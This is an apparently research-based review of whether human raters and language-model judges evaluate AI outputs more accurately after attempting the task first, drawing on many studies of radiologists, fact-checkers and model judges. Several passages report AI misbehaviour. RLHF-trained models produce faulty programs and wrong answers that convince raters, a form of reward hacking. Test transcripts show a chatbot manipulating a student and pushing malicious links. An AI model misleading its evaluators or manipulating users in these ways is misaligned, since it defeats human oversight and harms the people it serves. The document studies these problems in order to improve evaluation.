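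For a hospital that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, the procedure is better than giving doctors advice. It is less suitable for a developer who hires raters to find an AI's errors, because if a first rater correctly rejects an answer, a second rater of similar ability will overturn that verdict about half the time. The developer might do better to respond to any disagreement by examining the answer more closely than by taking a vote.

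The procedure works much better when the second person is more skilled. Using the studies that had recorded the same person's answers with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. When the second person came from the top third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was from the weakest third and by 5.6 points if the first person was from the strongest. When the second person came from the bottom third, the procedure did one to three points worse than AI advice. A developer could therefore let ordinary raters attempt every item and send only the disagreements to experts. The experts would still have many items to judge, since the first person and the AI disagreed on between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

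Skill made less difference to how people used advice. Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences between strong and weak performers in how strict they were about accepting advice or how well they told right advice from wrong. They had expected the weakest performers to accept more advice because they had the most to gain. The strong performers were still more accurate with advice, apparently because they needed it less often.

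Combining several people's answers may also work better if each person has first thought about the case alone. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among their eight radiologists in two studies. In the first, the radiologists gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. The vote on their final diagnoses was right on 73.3% of scans, compared with 69.3% for the AI and 68.0% for a vote on their unaided diagnoses. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, and the vote was right on 75.0% of scans, compared with 76.0% for the AI. Perhaps seeing the AI's diagnosis early led more of the radiologists to make the same mistakes, so a vote could correct fewer of them. But the vote beat the AI by only three scans out of 75 in the first study, and the two studies used partly different scans.

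### From reading a scan to grading a long answer

Nearly all of these people attempted an item without finding out whether they had succeeded. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI. A typical study had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice trials. Only ten had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. People and AI together tended to do better in those conditions than in ones without such feedback, relative to whichever was more accurate alone, especially if the AI also explained its answers.

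None of the 74 studies compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't, so something else about those ten may explain the result. Still, the result is consistent with how physicians in Peabody's study revised their estimates more after learning that they had answered a question wrongly.

The tasks also differ from most of the language model work that people rate. An AI that classifies a scan produces a label such as "cancer", perhaps with a percentage or a highlighted area. A radiologist who disagrees knows that one of them is wrong, but the label doesn't help settle which. A proof or a program shows its steps, so a rater who got a different result can find where the two solutions diverge and check that step. An attempt might therefore improve raters' ability to tell correct work from incorrect work more on long work than it did on scans.

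The evidence on explanations gives only limited reason to doubt this. Berger and colleagues also analysed 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer, and found no general improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. But those explanations mostly highlighted words, marked parts of an image or showed similar examples. They did not set out an argument that someone could check line by line. Only one of the ten main datasets used a language model, ChatGPT 3.5, which wrote fact-checks of news headlines. In that dataset, a separate group gave the unaided answers, so it doesn't test the effect of answering first.

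Attempting the task first is also less promising for long work. A radiologist nearly always finishes a diagnosis, whereas a rater may spend an hour on a program and still have nothing that runs. A rater who finishes has put in much more work than someone who clicked "cancer" or "no cancer", and may defend the result more stubbornly. A mismatch between the rater's program and the AI's is also weaker evidence of a mistake, because two good programs can look quite different.

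The finding that the veterinary radiologists took no extra time when they answered first is even less likely to carry over. They had to study the X-ray whichever answer came first, so making their own diagnosis was already most of the work. But writing a program is a separate job from reading one, so a rater who has an hour for an item and spends forty minutes on an attempt has only twenty left to read what the AI wrote.

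## Studies of people who rate the output of language models

The most direct test would be to give all raters the same language model outputs and randomly assign some to attempt the task first. A limited search found no published trial of this kind, so the evidence reviewed here is indirect. In one study, all participants answered each question before consulting the model, while most of the other studies did not require an attempt. Few of the studies measured how well the raters could do the task themselves.

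### How projects choose their raters

Some developers have used the same people to do a task and to judge it. When OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, the people who chose between the model's outputs also wrote example answers for it to imitate. According to Coyne, OpenAI screened applicants on both activities by checking how often their rankings agreed with its researchers' and having the researchers score their written answers to sensitive prompts. The correlation between those two scores would help show whether people who write better answers also rank answers better, at least by the researchers' standards.

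Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind. To train a fact-checking model, they had people write complete fact-checks, with searches, quotations and reasoning. The same people then compared pairs of fact-checks to train a reward model. These raters had plenty of experience doing the task, but neither description mentions raters attempting each item before ranking, or a comparison with people who only ranked.

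Coyne reports that in 2022 Anthropic looked mainly for raters who had sophisticated and varied conversations with the model. It did not filter them by how well they agreed with others about which answer was better, and it removed only a few whose work was very poor.

Smaller research projects have tended to check people's background and then test them on rating. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) used 21 raters with bachelor's degrees who had scored above 80% on ten examples meant to test whether they understood the guidelines. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), 23 people with a background in the humanities graded essays by a language model after a trial round on essays of known quality, some by professional essayists and some by middle-school pupils. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited fact-checkers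 from a group that the recruitment site Prolific had already screened for work on AI models.

An examiner's background is a poor predictor of how well they mark, so it makes sense to test people on rating itself. But the test has to be about as hard as the job. Someone who can tell a professional's essay from a twelve-year-old's may not be able to tell which of two competent essays by the same model is better.

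Some projects also let raters skip items. Raters for *Trust or Escalate* could occasionally skip a comparison they had no idea how to judge, if they gave a reason. Jain and colleagues let raters skip a sentence or say that they couldn't assess it confidently, but asked them to avoid doing either. Skipping keeps a guess out of the data only if the rater recognises it as a guess. It also means that the answers people find hardest to judge get the fewest ratings, so a reward model may learn least about them.

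### Answering first without knowing much

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-choice questions each. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then discussed the question with a chatbot based on an older OpenAI model and could change their answer. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers had earlier asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

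People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its original answer. When that answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right one. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that people ended up with about 82% of the chatbot's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

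Even this overstates how well people resisted the chatbot's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong earlier. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both.

These people gave up their first answers much more readily than the doctors who read scans. The average probability they assigned to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their own answers had been little better than chance, and they probably knew it. How firmly people hold on to a first answer may therefore depend on how much they think they know. If raters know too little to answer well, making them answer first may only record a guess before they defer to the AI.

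Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show what difference answering first made. It did test another way of making people consider alternatives, by having a randomly chosen half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This half moved less towards the chatbot's answer, multiplying the odds they gave it by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the other half.

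Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, developers could get some of the benefit of having raters attempt the task by showing them a rival answer instead.

Recchia and colleagues also gave people four tests of reasoning. Accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and skill at formal logic (0.15), but not significantly with the other two. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. The tests measured general reasoning rather than knowledge of law, medicine or Lojban, so they provide little evidence about the value of task skill.

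A reanalysis in the same paper suggests that knowledge of the subject can matter more. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues found that on the factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If Recchia and colleagues are right, though, people contributed mainly by knowing things the model didn't, and they will have fewer chances to do so as models improve.

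In a second experiment, people read long answers by a newer model, GPT-4, and could research its claims online. After their research, they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Time spent on a question after seeing the AI's answer may therefore have a different effect from time spent on it before.

### Skilled raters and persuasive errors

The raters in the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues had more relevant skills. Students checked programs, and another 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, checked answers about long passages. All of them earned more for correct verdicts. The students still misjudged 45.7% of the programs the model wrote after RLHF, up from 31.3% before it. With one of the reward models, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the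 two possible answers.

The raters relied on simple tests to check programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. RLHF produced faulty programs that passed all of the raters' tests. A rater who had first written a solution would have had to think about awkward inputs and might then have tested them, if the ten-minute limit left time.

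Critics who later examined the study's code found that the training cut the stories for the reading task to about a tenth of their average length, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward models did not receive any of the stories' text. Under those conditions, a model can earn more reward only by sounding convincing. When the critics repeated one version of the training with complete stories and a newer model, that model's answers became more accurate.

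One reply to this criticism is that other developers also cut long texts and real raters often lack the time to read everything. The critics did not repeat the tests with people, and most of their work concerned the reading task. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't change what the raters did.

Wen and colleagues assessed their raters' skill by how often the ratings were correct, which is the outcome that skill is supposed to explain. A separate test of how well each rater could answer the questions or write the programs would have shown whether the raters who did best on it were also the hardest to mislead.

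### When rejecting an answer means doing the work

Some rating systems ask people to do the task only if they reject the AI's answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this in an experiment with 2,784 people. They showed people tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. People who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong put in less effort and accepted more of the wrong figures than people who didn't have to.

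Raters attempted the item themselves only after rejecting the AI's figure, when they had to find the right one. Accepting the AI's figure was therefore the easiest way to finish. An attempt made before seeing the AI's answer takes the same effort whether the rater later accepts or rejects that answer, so it should not discourage rejection in this way. A developer who wants both a verdict and a corrected answer might do better to get them from different people.

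Beck and colleagues had surveyed the same people a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation, which predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation accepted too much of the AI's output. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

Scepticism may have helped only because it made people stricter, since in half the conditions the first three of the ten suggestions were wrong. The researchers recorded demographics, attitudes and behaviour during the task, but did not list a test of how well people could find the figures without a suggestion. Some of the sceptics may therefore have been better at reading tables.

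### How useful lay raters' own answers would be

Xu and colleagues collected people's own answers to 1,886 questions. These included science problems, puzzles, questions about long stories, factual questions, and transcripts to check for suspicious behavior by an AI assistant. People could use the internet and other AI tools but were told not to rely on AI alone. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, answered the same questions. After the researchers excluded one set that was too easy for the model, it answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. Individuals were correct 43.5% of the time, and the majority answer from each group of raters was correct 49.9% of the time.

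These results show roughly what would happen if ordinary raters attempted each question and compared their answers with the model's. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The majority was right on about 60% of the questions the model got right and 29% of those it got wrong, so their errors overlapped a good deal.

When either the majority or the model was right, but not both, the model was right about three times out of four. If a developer had accepted the model's answer only when it matched the majority's, the decisions to accept or reject would have been right on between 50% and 72% of the questions, depending on how often the majority and the model gave the same wrong answer. Accepting every answer would have been right on 69%. Checking answers against three or so attempts per question would therefore have improved accuracy by a few percentage points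 at most, and the most capable current models make fewer errors than GPT-5-mini.

People did about as well as the model on one set of transcripts, in which a chatbot posing as a tutor sometimes tried to manipulate a student. The raters' majority vote was right on 83.3% and the model on 81.7%, a difference of one transcript out of 60. People tended to notice when the chatbot was coaxing someone into revealing information, while the model tended to notice technical threats such as suspicious links. A disagreement between people and an AI is a better reason to look again when they are good at different parts of a task.

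Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the model had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly. People followed its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

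The other kind of help resembled a partial attempt. The model broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which it had low confidence. It then combined its answers with theirs into a final answer. On questions the model had got right on its own, the final answers were right 35.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for people working without help. On questions it had got wrong, they were right 20.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% without help. Neither difference was statistically significant.

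This is a poor test of whether partial attempts help. In the paper's analysis, people answered without seeing the model's answers to the smaller questions, but in its description of the screen, those answers were visible. People also contributed little, because they received only about a fifth of the smaller questions and almost none of those about long stories, where the final answers improved the most.

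The way the model divided up the questions also caused errors. In one transcript, a chatbot tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten smaller questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. In this condition, the final answers were wrong for every transcript about suspicious behaviour. If raters make partial attempts, someone has to check that the parts cover what the rating is supposed to measure.

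### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues studied people who checked single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Working alone, 475 people recruited online agreed with the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers on 75.1% of sentences. An AI fact-checker agreed with it on 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it agreed only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

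The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Unaided raters were right on 67.3%. Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations it had selected raised this to 73.3%. This was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help, and with that many tests, one such result could easily occur by chance.

The next table compares three of the groups. The last figure for agreement with wrong verdicts was calculated from that group's overall accuracy. Raters who did not see the AI's verdict could still agree with it by reaching the same one.

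| What raters saw | Agreed with the AI's right verdicts | Agreed with its wrong verdicts | Discrimination (d′) | Strictness (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 39% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict mainly made people more willing to agree with it. With the quotations alone, people seem to have got better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, perhaps because they still had to reach their own conclusion, as they would when attempting an item themselves, but had less searching to do. Search results without the selected quotations did not help, so finding the relevant passages may have been the hard part.

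Raters from the same pool later did the task again, after gaining more experience checking facts for this and other projects. Working unaided, they were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, making about 30% fewer errors than in the first round. They were 74.1% accurate on the difficult sentences. This is the clearest sign in these studies that experience might improve raters.

This isn't a clean test of practice, however, because the researchers did not randomly assign experience and weaker raters may have dropped out. The raters also practised checking sentences and never had to write answers like Gemini's. The difference between rating and doing is partly a matter of definition here, since checking sentences is itself a fact-checker's task. The raters' experience therefore counts as practice at the task for judging the AI fact-checker's work, but only as rating experience for judging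 Gemini's.

The quotations no longer helped the more experienced raters. When these raters saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, their accuracy on the difficult sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%, which would undo more than half of their improvement since the earlier round. Experience evidently did not stop them from following a wrong verdict, so a developer who pays for practice may also need to hide the AI's verdict until raters have reached their own.

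Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy, whether or not raters had help from the AI. This may be because they were already trying, or because extra effort couldn't make up for what they didn't know.

### Steps that a rater can follow

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of a solution affects how well people find errors in it. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then added one error to some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for errors in the six versions of one problem.

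The formats included a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. With the plain steps, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. With the plan, those rates were 57.1% and 19.2%. With the list of smaller problems, people found 90.5% of the real errors but reported errors in 20.8% of the sound solutions.

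These differences can't be due to strictness alone, because people using the plain steps both found more errors and raised fewer false alarms. But each format received only about 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty solutions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People's preferences did not predict their performance well. The plan was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes, and the list of smaller problems was the one that most people said helped them locate errors.

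Nobody had to solve the problem first, though people may have worked out parts of it as they read. This is easy with a plain series of steps, because the reader can redo one calculation and compare the result before moving on. With a plan, the reader has to judge a general approach before there is anything to calculate. If this difference explains the results, raters could get much of the benefit of attempting a problem by reworking the solution one step at a time, without finding their own method.

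The design also gave people help that raters seldom have. Each person saw the same problem six times, usually with some sound solutions among the faulty ones, so they could use the solutions they had already read as reference answers. The random order kept the comparison between formats fair, but people would probably have found fewer errors if they had seen only one solution.

Lim and colleagues asked people about their technical background and experience with AI, but reported the results by format, not by background. The reported results therefore don't show whether people who could have solved the problem themselves were better at finding the error, or whether a clear enough layout makes that skill less important.

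## Language models that solve a problem before judging an answer to it

In people, attempting a problem, solving it and having a correct answer available usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one improves a rating. Researchers can separate them with a model judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. The same model can judge the same answer with and without solving the problem first, because it keeps no memory of the earlier judgment. Researchers can also give the model a correct solution, an incorrect one or none.

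Researchers still can't choose which problems a model solves. It tends to solve the easier ones, whose answers may also be easier to judge. Tests that give the model an answer avoid this difficulty, so they are the clearest evidence here.

### Solving a problem and misjudging it anyway

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems in general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science. Separately, the models chose the better of two answers to each problem, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows averages over the three subjects for three of the models.

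| Model | Problems solved | Better answer chosen | Better answer chosen when shown the solution | Wrong choice on a problem it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, small (7B) | 50% | 60% | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5, larger (32B) | 65% | 67% | 95% | 29% |
| The larger model with extra training in reasoning | 82% | 79% | 94% | 16% |

The last column shows what Sun and colleagues call the solve-to-judge gap. In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must be on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The small model got this answer when asked to solve the problem, but as a judge it preferred an answer that halved the 4 instead of doubling it and got a sum of 4.

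Models that solved more problems were better judges overall, as expected if skill at the task helps. Within a single model, the link between solving a problem and judging answers to it correctly was sometimes much weaker. The published figures imply that the small model chose correctly on about 63% of the problems it had solved and 58% of those it had not. For the model with extra training in reasoning, the implied figures were about 84% and 65%.

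Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses. The graduate science questions have four options, and the small model got 32% of them right, so it probably guessed most of its right answers. Lucky guesses are much rarer on the mathematics problems, yet the small model still misjudged 34% of those it had solved.

Sun and colleagues then trained the small model to write its own solution before giving a verdict. It earned half a point each for a right solution and a right verdict. For tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing, a separate reward model scored the solution, which earned its half point if its score was closer to the better answer's than to the worse one's. After training on about 20,000 pairs, the model's average judging accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%, and its solve-to-judge gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%.

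They also tried each reward alone. The next table gives accuracy on pairs where one answer is verifiably right.

| Training | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Reward for right solutions only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Reward for right verdicts only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both rewards | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding verdicts alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. Rewarding solutions alone made the model a worse judge, perhaps because careful verdicts earned it no reward. If people learn in a similar way, an hour of solving problems might not help raters much unless they also practise using their solutions to judge other answers.

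### Judging against a self-written answer

An earlier method gets a model to use its own answer without any special training. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 models reply to a user's request. The models then criticised two other replies, using their own as a reference, and picked the one that was best for humanity. This made most of the models less likely to favour whichever reply came first. On requests for help, that bias fell from 51% to 43% in the medium-sized model and from 37% to 27% in the largest. The smallest model also became less biased, but it failed to give a usable verdict 21% of the time, up from 14%.

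Bao and colleagues trained reward models on these verdicts. With the medium-sized judge, the reward models agreed with people's choices 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best rival method. But as part of the new method, Bao and colleagues also asked the judge several times, with the replies in different orders, and took a majority vote. Without the vote, accuracy on one dataset fell from 81.5% to 63.8%. They did not report accuracy with the vote but without the self-written answer, so the vote may explain most of the improvement.

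Comparing a judge's scores on problems it can and can't solve is also less informative than it looks. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models decide whether weaker models' answers were right. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it could answer itself and 33% on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted, and it depends heavily on how many of the answers being judged are right. With no change in discrimination or strictness, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would have an F1 of 95% if nine in ten answers were right, but only 54% if two in ten were.

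The weaker models probably also failed the questions that the judges could not solve, and the judges were lenient. The share of answers they marked right was on average 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. After accounting for whether each answer was right, Lin and colleagues found only a weak connection between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it.

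The connection became much stronger when the judges used their own answers as references, with the correlation rising by an average of 0.35. A verdict then depended more on whether the judge's own answer was right, which is good for a judge that usually succeeds but bad for one that usually fails. The rise in correlation therefore doesn't mean that the judges became more accurate by the same amount.

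### Judging against a given answer

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, more directly compared reference answers that a model wrote itself with ones it was given. Eleven models chose the better reply in each pair across five datasets, with people's choices as the ground truth. Each model did this without a reference answer, with one it had written itself, and with one from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

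| Reference answer | Instructions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 72.3% |
| The judge's own | Standard | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's | Standard | 74.0% |
| None | Rewritten | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o's | Rewritten, with guidance on using the reference | 79.1% |

With the standard instructions, a self-written answer added one point and a stronger model's answer added 1.7. Both gains are small given that each average has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The reference became much more useful when the judge's instructions were to check facts against it and compare how closely each reply matched its quality. A simpler instruction to pick the reply more similar to the reference achieved 77.7%. Human raters might likewise get little from their own attempts unless someone shows them how to use those attempts in judging.

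GPT-4o is a closer comparison because it judged with its own answers as references under the improved instructions. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, it was right 85.4% of the time without a reference and 86.8% with its own. When people corrected some of its reference answers, accuracy rose to 88.4%. Both gains were small, at 1.4 points from the model's own answers and another 1.6 from the corrections.

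The gains can be much larger when the judge is unlikely to produce the right answer itself. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2024) gave judges "privileged information", meaning help that the models being evaluated did not receive. On difficult questions about images, they measured the correlation between a judge's ratings and the average of about five people's ratings. A reference answer written by an expert raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 0.28 to 0.49 for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rating guidelines alone hardly helped, but adding them and a description of the image to the reference answer raised the correlations to 0.64 and 0.58.

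The people whose ratings set the standard had also seen the expert answers, so part of the improvement may come from giving the judge the same information they had. On another benchmark, where the help consisted of rating guidelines instead of solutions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested judges on Olympiad-level mathematics. Seeing the solution raised the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings and those of human experts from 0.34 to 0.71. A program that checked only whether the final answers were right reached 0.60. Much of the benefit of a full solution may therefore come from knowing the final answer, which a rater could compare in seconds.

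Sun and colleagues' first table gives a rough idea of how much of this benefit a judge could get by producing its own answers. Seeing the solution raised the small model's accuracy by 23 points, but the model could solve only half the problems itself. If it judged those as well as it did with a given solution, and the rest no worse than before, its accuracy would rise by about ten points, less than half the benefit of a given solution. Its wrong answers could reduce that gain.

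### Finding the error

A right answer is less helpful when the judge has to find out where a solution goes wrong. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models faulty step-by-step solutions and asked for the first wrong step. They tried this with no help, with the official solution, and with a version of the faulty solution that the model had first corrected by consulting the official one. For five of the six models, the average results were:

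| Problems | No solution | Official solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school level | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| More advanced | 30% | 38% | 44% |

The official solution often took a different route from the faulty one, so their steps did not line up, while the corrected version kept the original method and changed only what was wrong. Like the official solution, a human rater's own solution may use a different method from the AI's, so it could show that the AI's answer is wrong but not where.

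The sixth model, a version of Qwen specially trained in mathematics, was good at solving the problems but poor at finding errors. On the easier set, its accuracy fell from 45% with no help to 30% with the official solution and 19% with its own corrected version. In its corrections, it often left the original error in place and introduced new ones later to reach the official answer. In a sample that Srivatsa and colleagues checked, about 70% of its corrections were right, compared with more than 93% for most of the other models.

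Across all six models, whether a model could solve a problem made little difference to whether it found the error. This is partly because most of the models could solve nearly all the easier problems, which left few failures to compare. Every solution in the test also contained an error, so the results don't show whether help made the models better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

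### When the judge's answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested a strict form of item attempt on programming tasks. The judge had to write a solution before seeing any candidate programs, and then compared each candidate with it. An automatic search kept the candidates the judge scored highest and generated more like them. On one task the judge's solution was right, and faulty programs stopped getting high scores. On another the solution was wrong, and more faulty programs got high scores than when the judge hadn't written one first. In one run, the search settled on programs exactly as flawed as the judge's own.

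The matching model predicts this for a rater who shares the AI's errors. The damage was greater here because the search rewarded programs for agreeing with the judge. In RLHF, a mistake that many raters make in their own attempts could spread the same way.

The order of the steps matters too. Gozel cites earlier research in which a judge accepted most wrong answers when it could see the answer while reasoning, but hardly any when it had to commit to its own answer first. Telling a rater to "work it out yourself" may therefore have little effect if the AI's answer is already on the screen.

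A wrong answer from someone else can also make a model a worse judge. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models graded physics answers against solutions that the researchers had slightly altered to make them wrong. On five questions, all five models gave no marks to answers that a human grader had given full marks. Even correct solutions gave the models only limited help with rough estimates and other questions that have many acceptable answers.

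However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges often ignored the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring it would protect a judge from some false references, but would also stop true ones from correcting the judge's mistakes. Still, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference could judge answers accurately even after getting the question wrong themselves.

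A reference from a weaker model can still help a judge. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B was right 80.3% of the time without a reference, but 85.0% and 83.4% of the time with references from two weaker models. A second attempt can apparently help the judge notice something it would have missed.

### Where people differ from model judges

When a model uses its own answer to judge another, its answer is just more text to read, much like an answer from any other source. Working on one problem may also make a person better at the next, but a model keeps nothing between problems unless someone retrains it or shows it the earlier work. These experiments could therefore miss much of what people gain from practice.

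Experiments on models could also miss some of the harm that attempting a task does to human judgment. Models don't get tired after a long attempt or take pride in the result, so a method that improves their verdicts might make a person's worse. Sun and colleagues' small model could often produce the right answer and still choose the wrong one, and training it to rely more on its own solution made it a better judge. People tend to keep their own wrong answers, so many may instead need to learn when to doubt their solutions.

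Before using models as judges, Gozel asked them to solve the same tasks and checked their solutions with hidden tests. The more expensive model usually failed a task that a cheaper one solved every time, and the cheaper one was much harder to fool on that task. A few attempts at the work were a better guide to a model's judging than its general reputation for ability. These results suggest a precaution that would be easy to try with human raters. A developer could first give raters a few problems with known answers, then ask them to attempt an item before judging it only when it is the kind of problem they usually get right.

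## What practice costs and what the same money could buy instead

Developers pay raters for the time they spend practicing a task or attempting each item before judging it. The same money could go to more raters, better raters, clearer instructions or reference answers, so practice is worth buying only if it improves ratings more than those would.

### What a rater's time costs

Pay for AI training work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's summary of 3,262 advertised rates, listed a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), from the same site, listed a median of $60 for coding. The site's *AI Training Rate Card* listed rates from $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform.

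These are advertised rates from a site that earns commission on some sign-ups, and many raters earn less. *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), a page by Mercor, which recruits people for this work, put average pay at about $31 an hour in early 2026. In late 2025, Business Insider described a Mercor project that paid $16 an hour, a rate that three of the company's workers called particularly low.

At the $50 median, a four-minute rating costs $3.33. The calculations below use that figure.

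### Five kinds of training compared

The best price comparison comes from *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online jobs, to answer questions that usually took several web searches. Workers in all five groups were meant to answer five test questions. Four of the groups first trained on the same two practice questions, each group in a different way.

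| Training | Test answers that were right | Pay for training, per worker | Workers who got as far as finishing a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0.00 | 53% |
| Answered the two questions | 54% | $2.43 | 25% |
| Answered them, then saw an expert's solutions | 51% | $2.44 | 26% |
| Only read the expert's solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 52% |
| Checked other workers' solutions | 55% | $1.00 | 44% |

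Reading the expert's solutions was the cheapest training and produced the highest accuracy. Over five test questions, workers who read them got 0.65 more right on average than workers with no training, at a cost of about 31 cents per extra right answer. Workers who answered the two practice questions got 0.30 more right than those with no training, at about $8 per extra right answer. If workers stayed for 500 questions and the benefit lasted, practice would cost about 8 cents per extra right answer.

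But that benefit may not be real. When Doroudi and colleagues compared each kind of training with none, only two kinds, reading the expert's solutions and checking other workers' solutions, significantly changed the share of right answers. Among workers who finished all five questions, only reading the expert's solutions did.

Workers were also more likely to quit if they were assigned practice questions. A quarter of them finished a test question, compared with about half of those who had no training or only read solutions. A developer would therefore have to recruit about twice as many people to get the same number of raters. The people who stayed may also have been more persistent or more able than those who left, in which case the six-point gain from practice is an overestimate.

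Surprisingly, people who answered the questions and then saw the solutions did worse than people who only read the solutions. Those who answered first did learn to avoid one error, giving the answer to an intermediate step as the final answer. On one test question, this error made up 31% of their wrong answers, compared with 61% for people with no training. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that people who answered first looked at the solution only to see what they had got wrong, and so missed the expert's search strategies.

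These figures measure how well people did the task, not how well they judged anyone else's work. A rater who has learned to spot one tempting error might catch it in an AI's answers without becoming much better at searching. Practice with feedback could therefore be more useful to raters than its 51% suggests. Reading solutions could be less useful if a clear solution makes a task look easier than it is.

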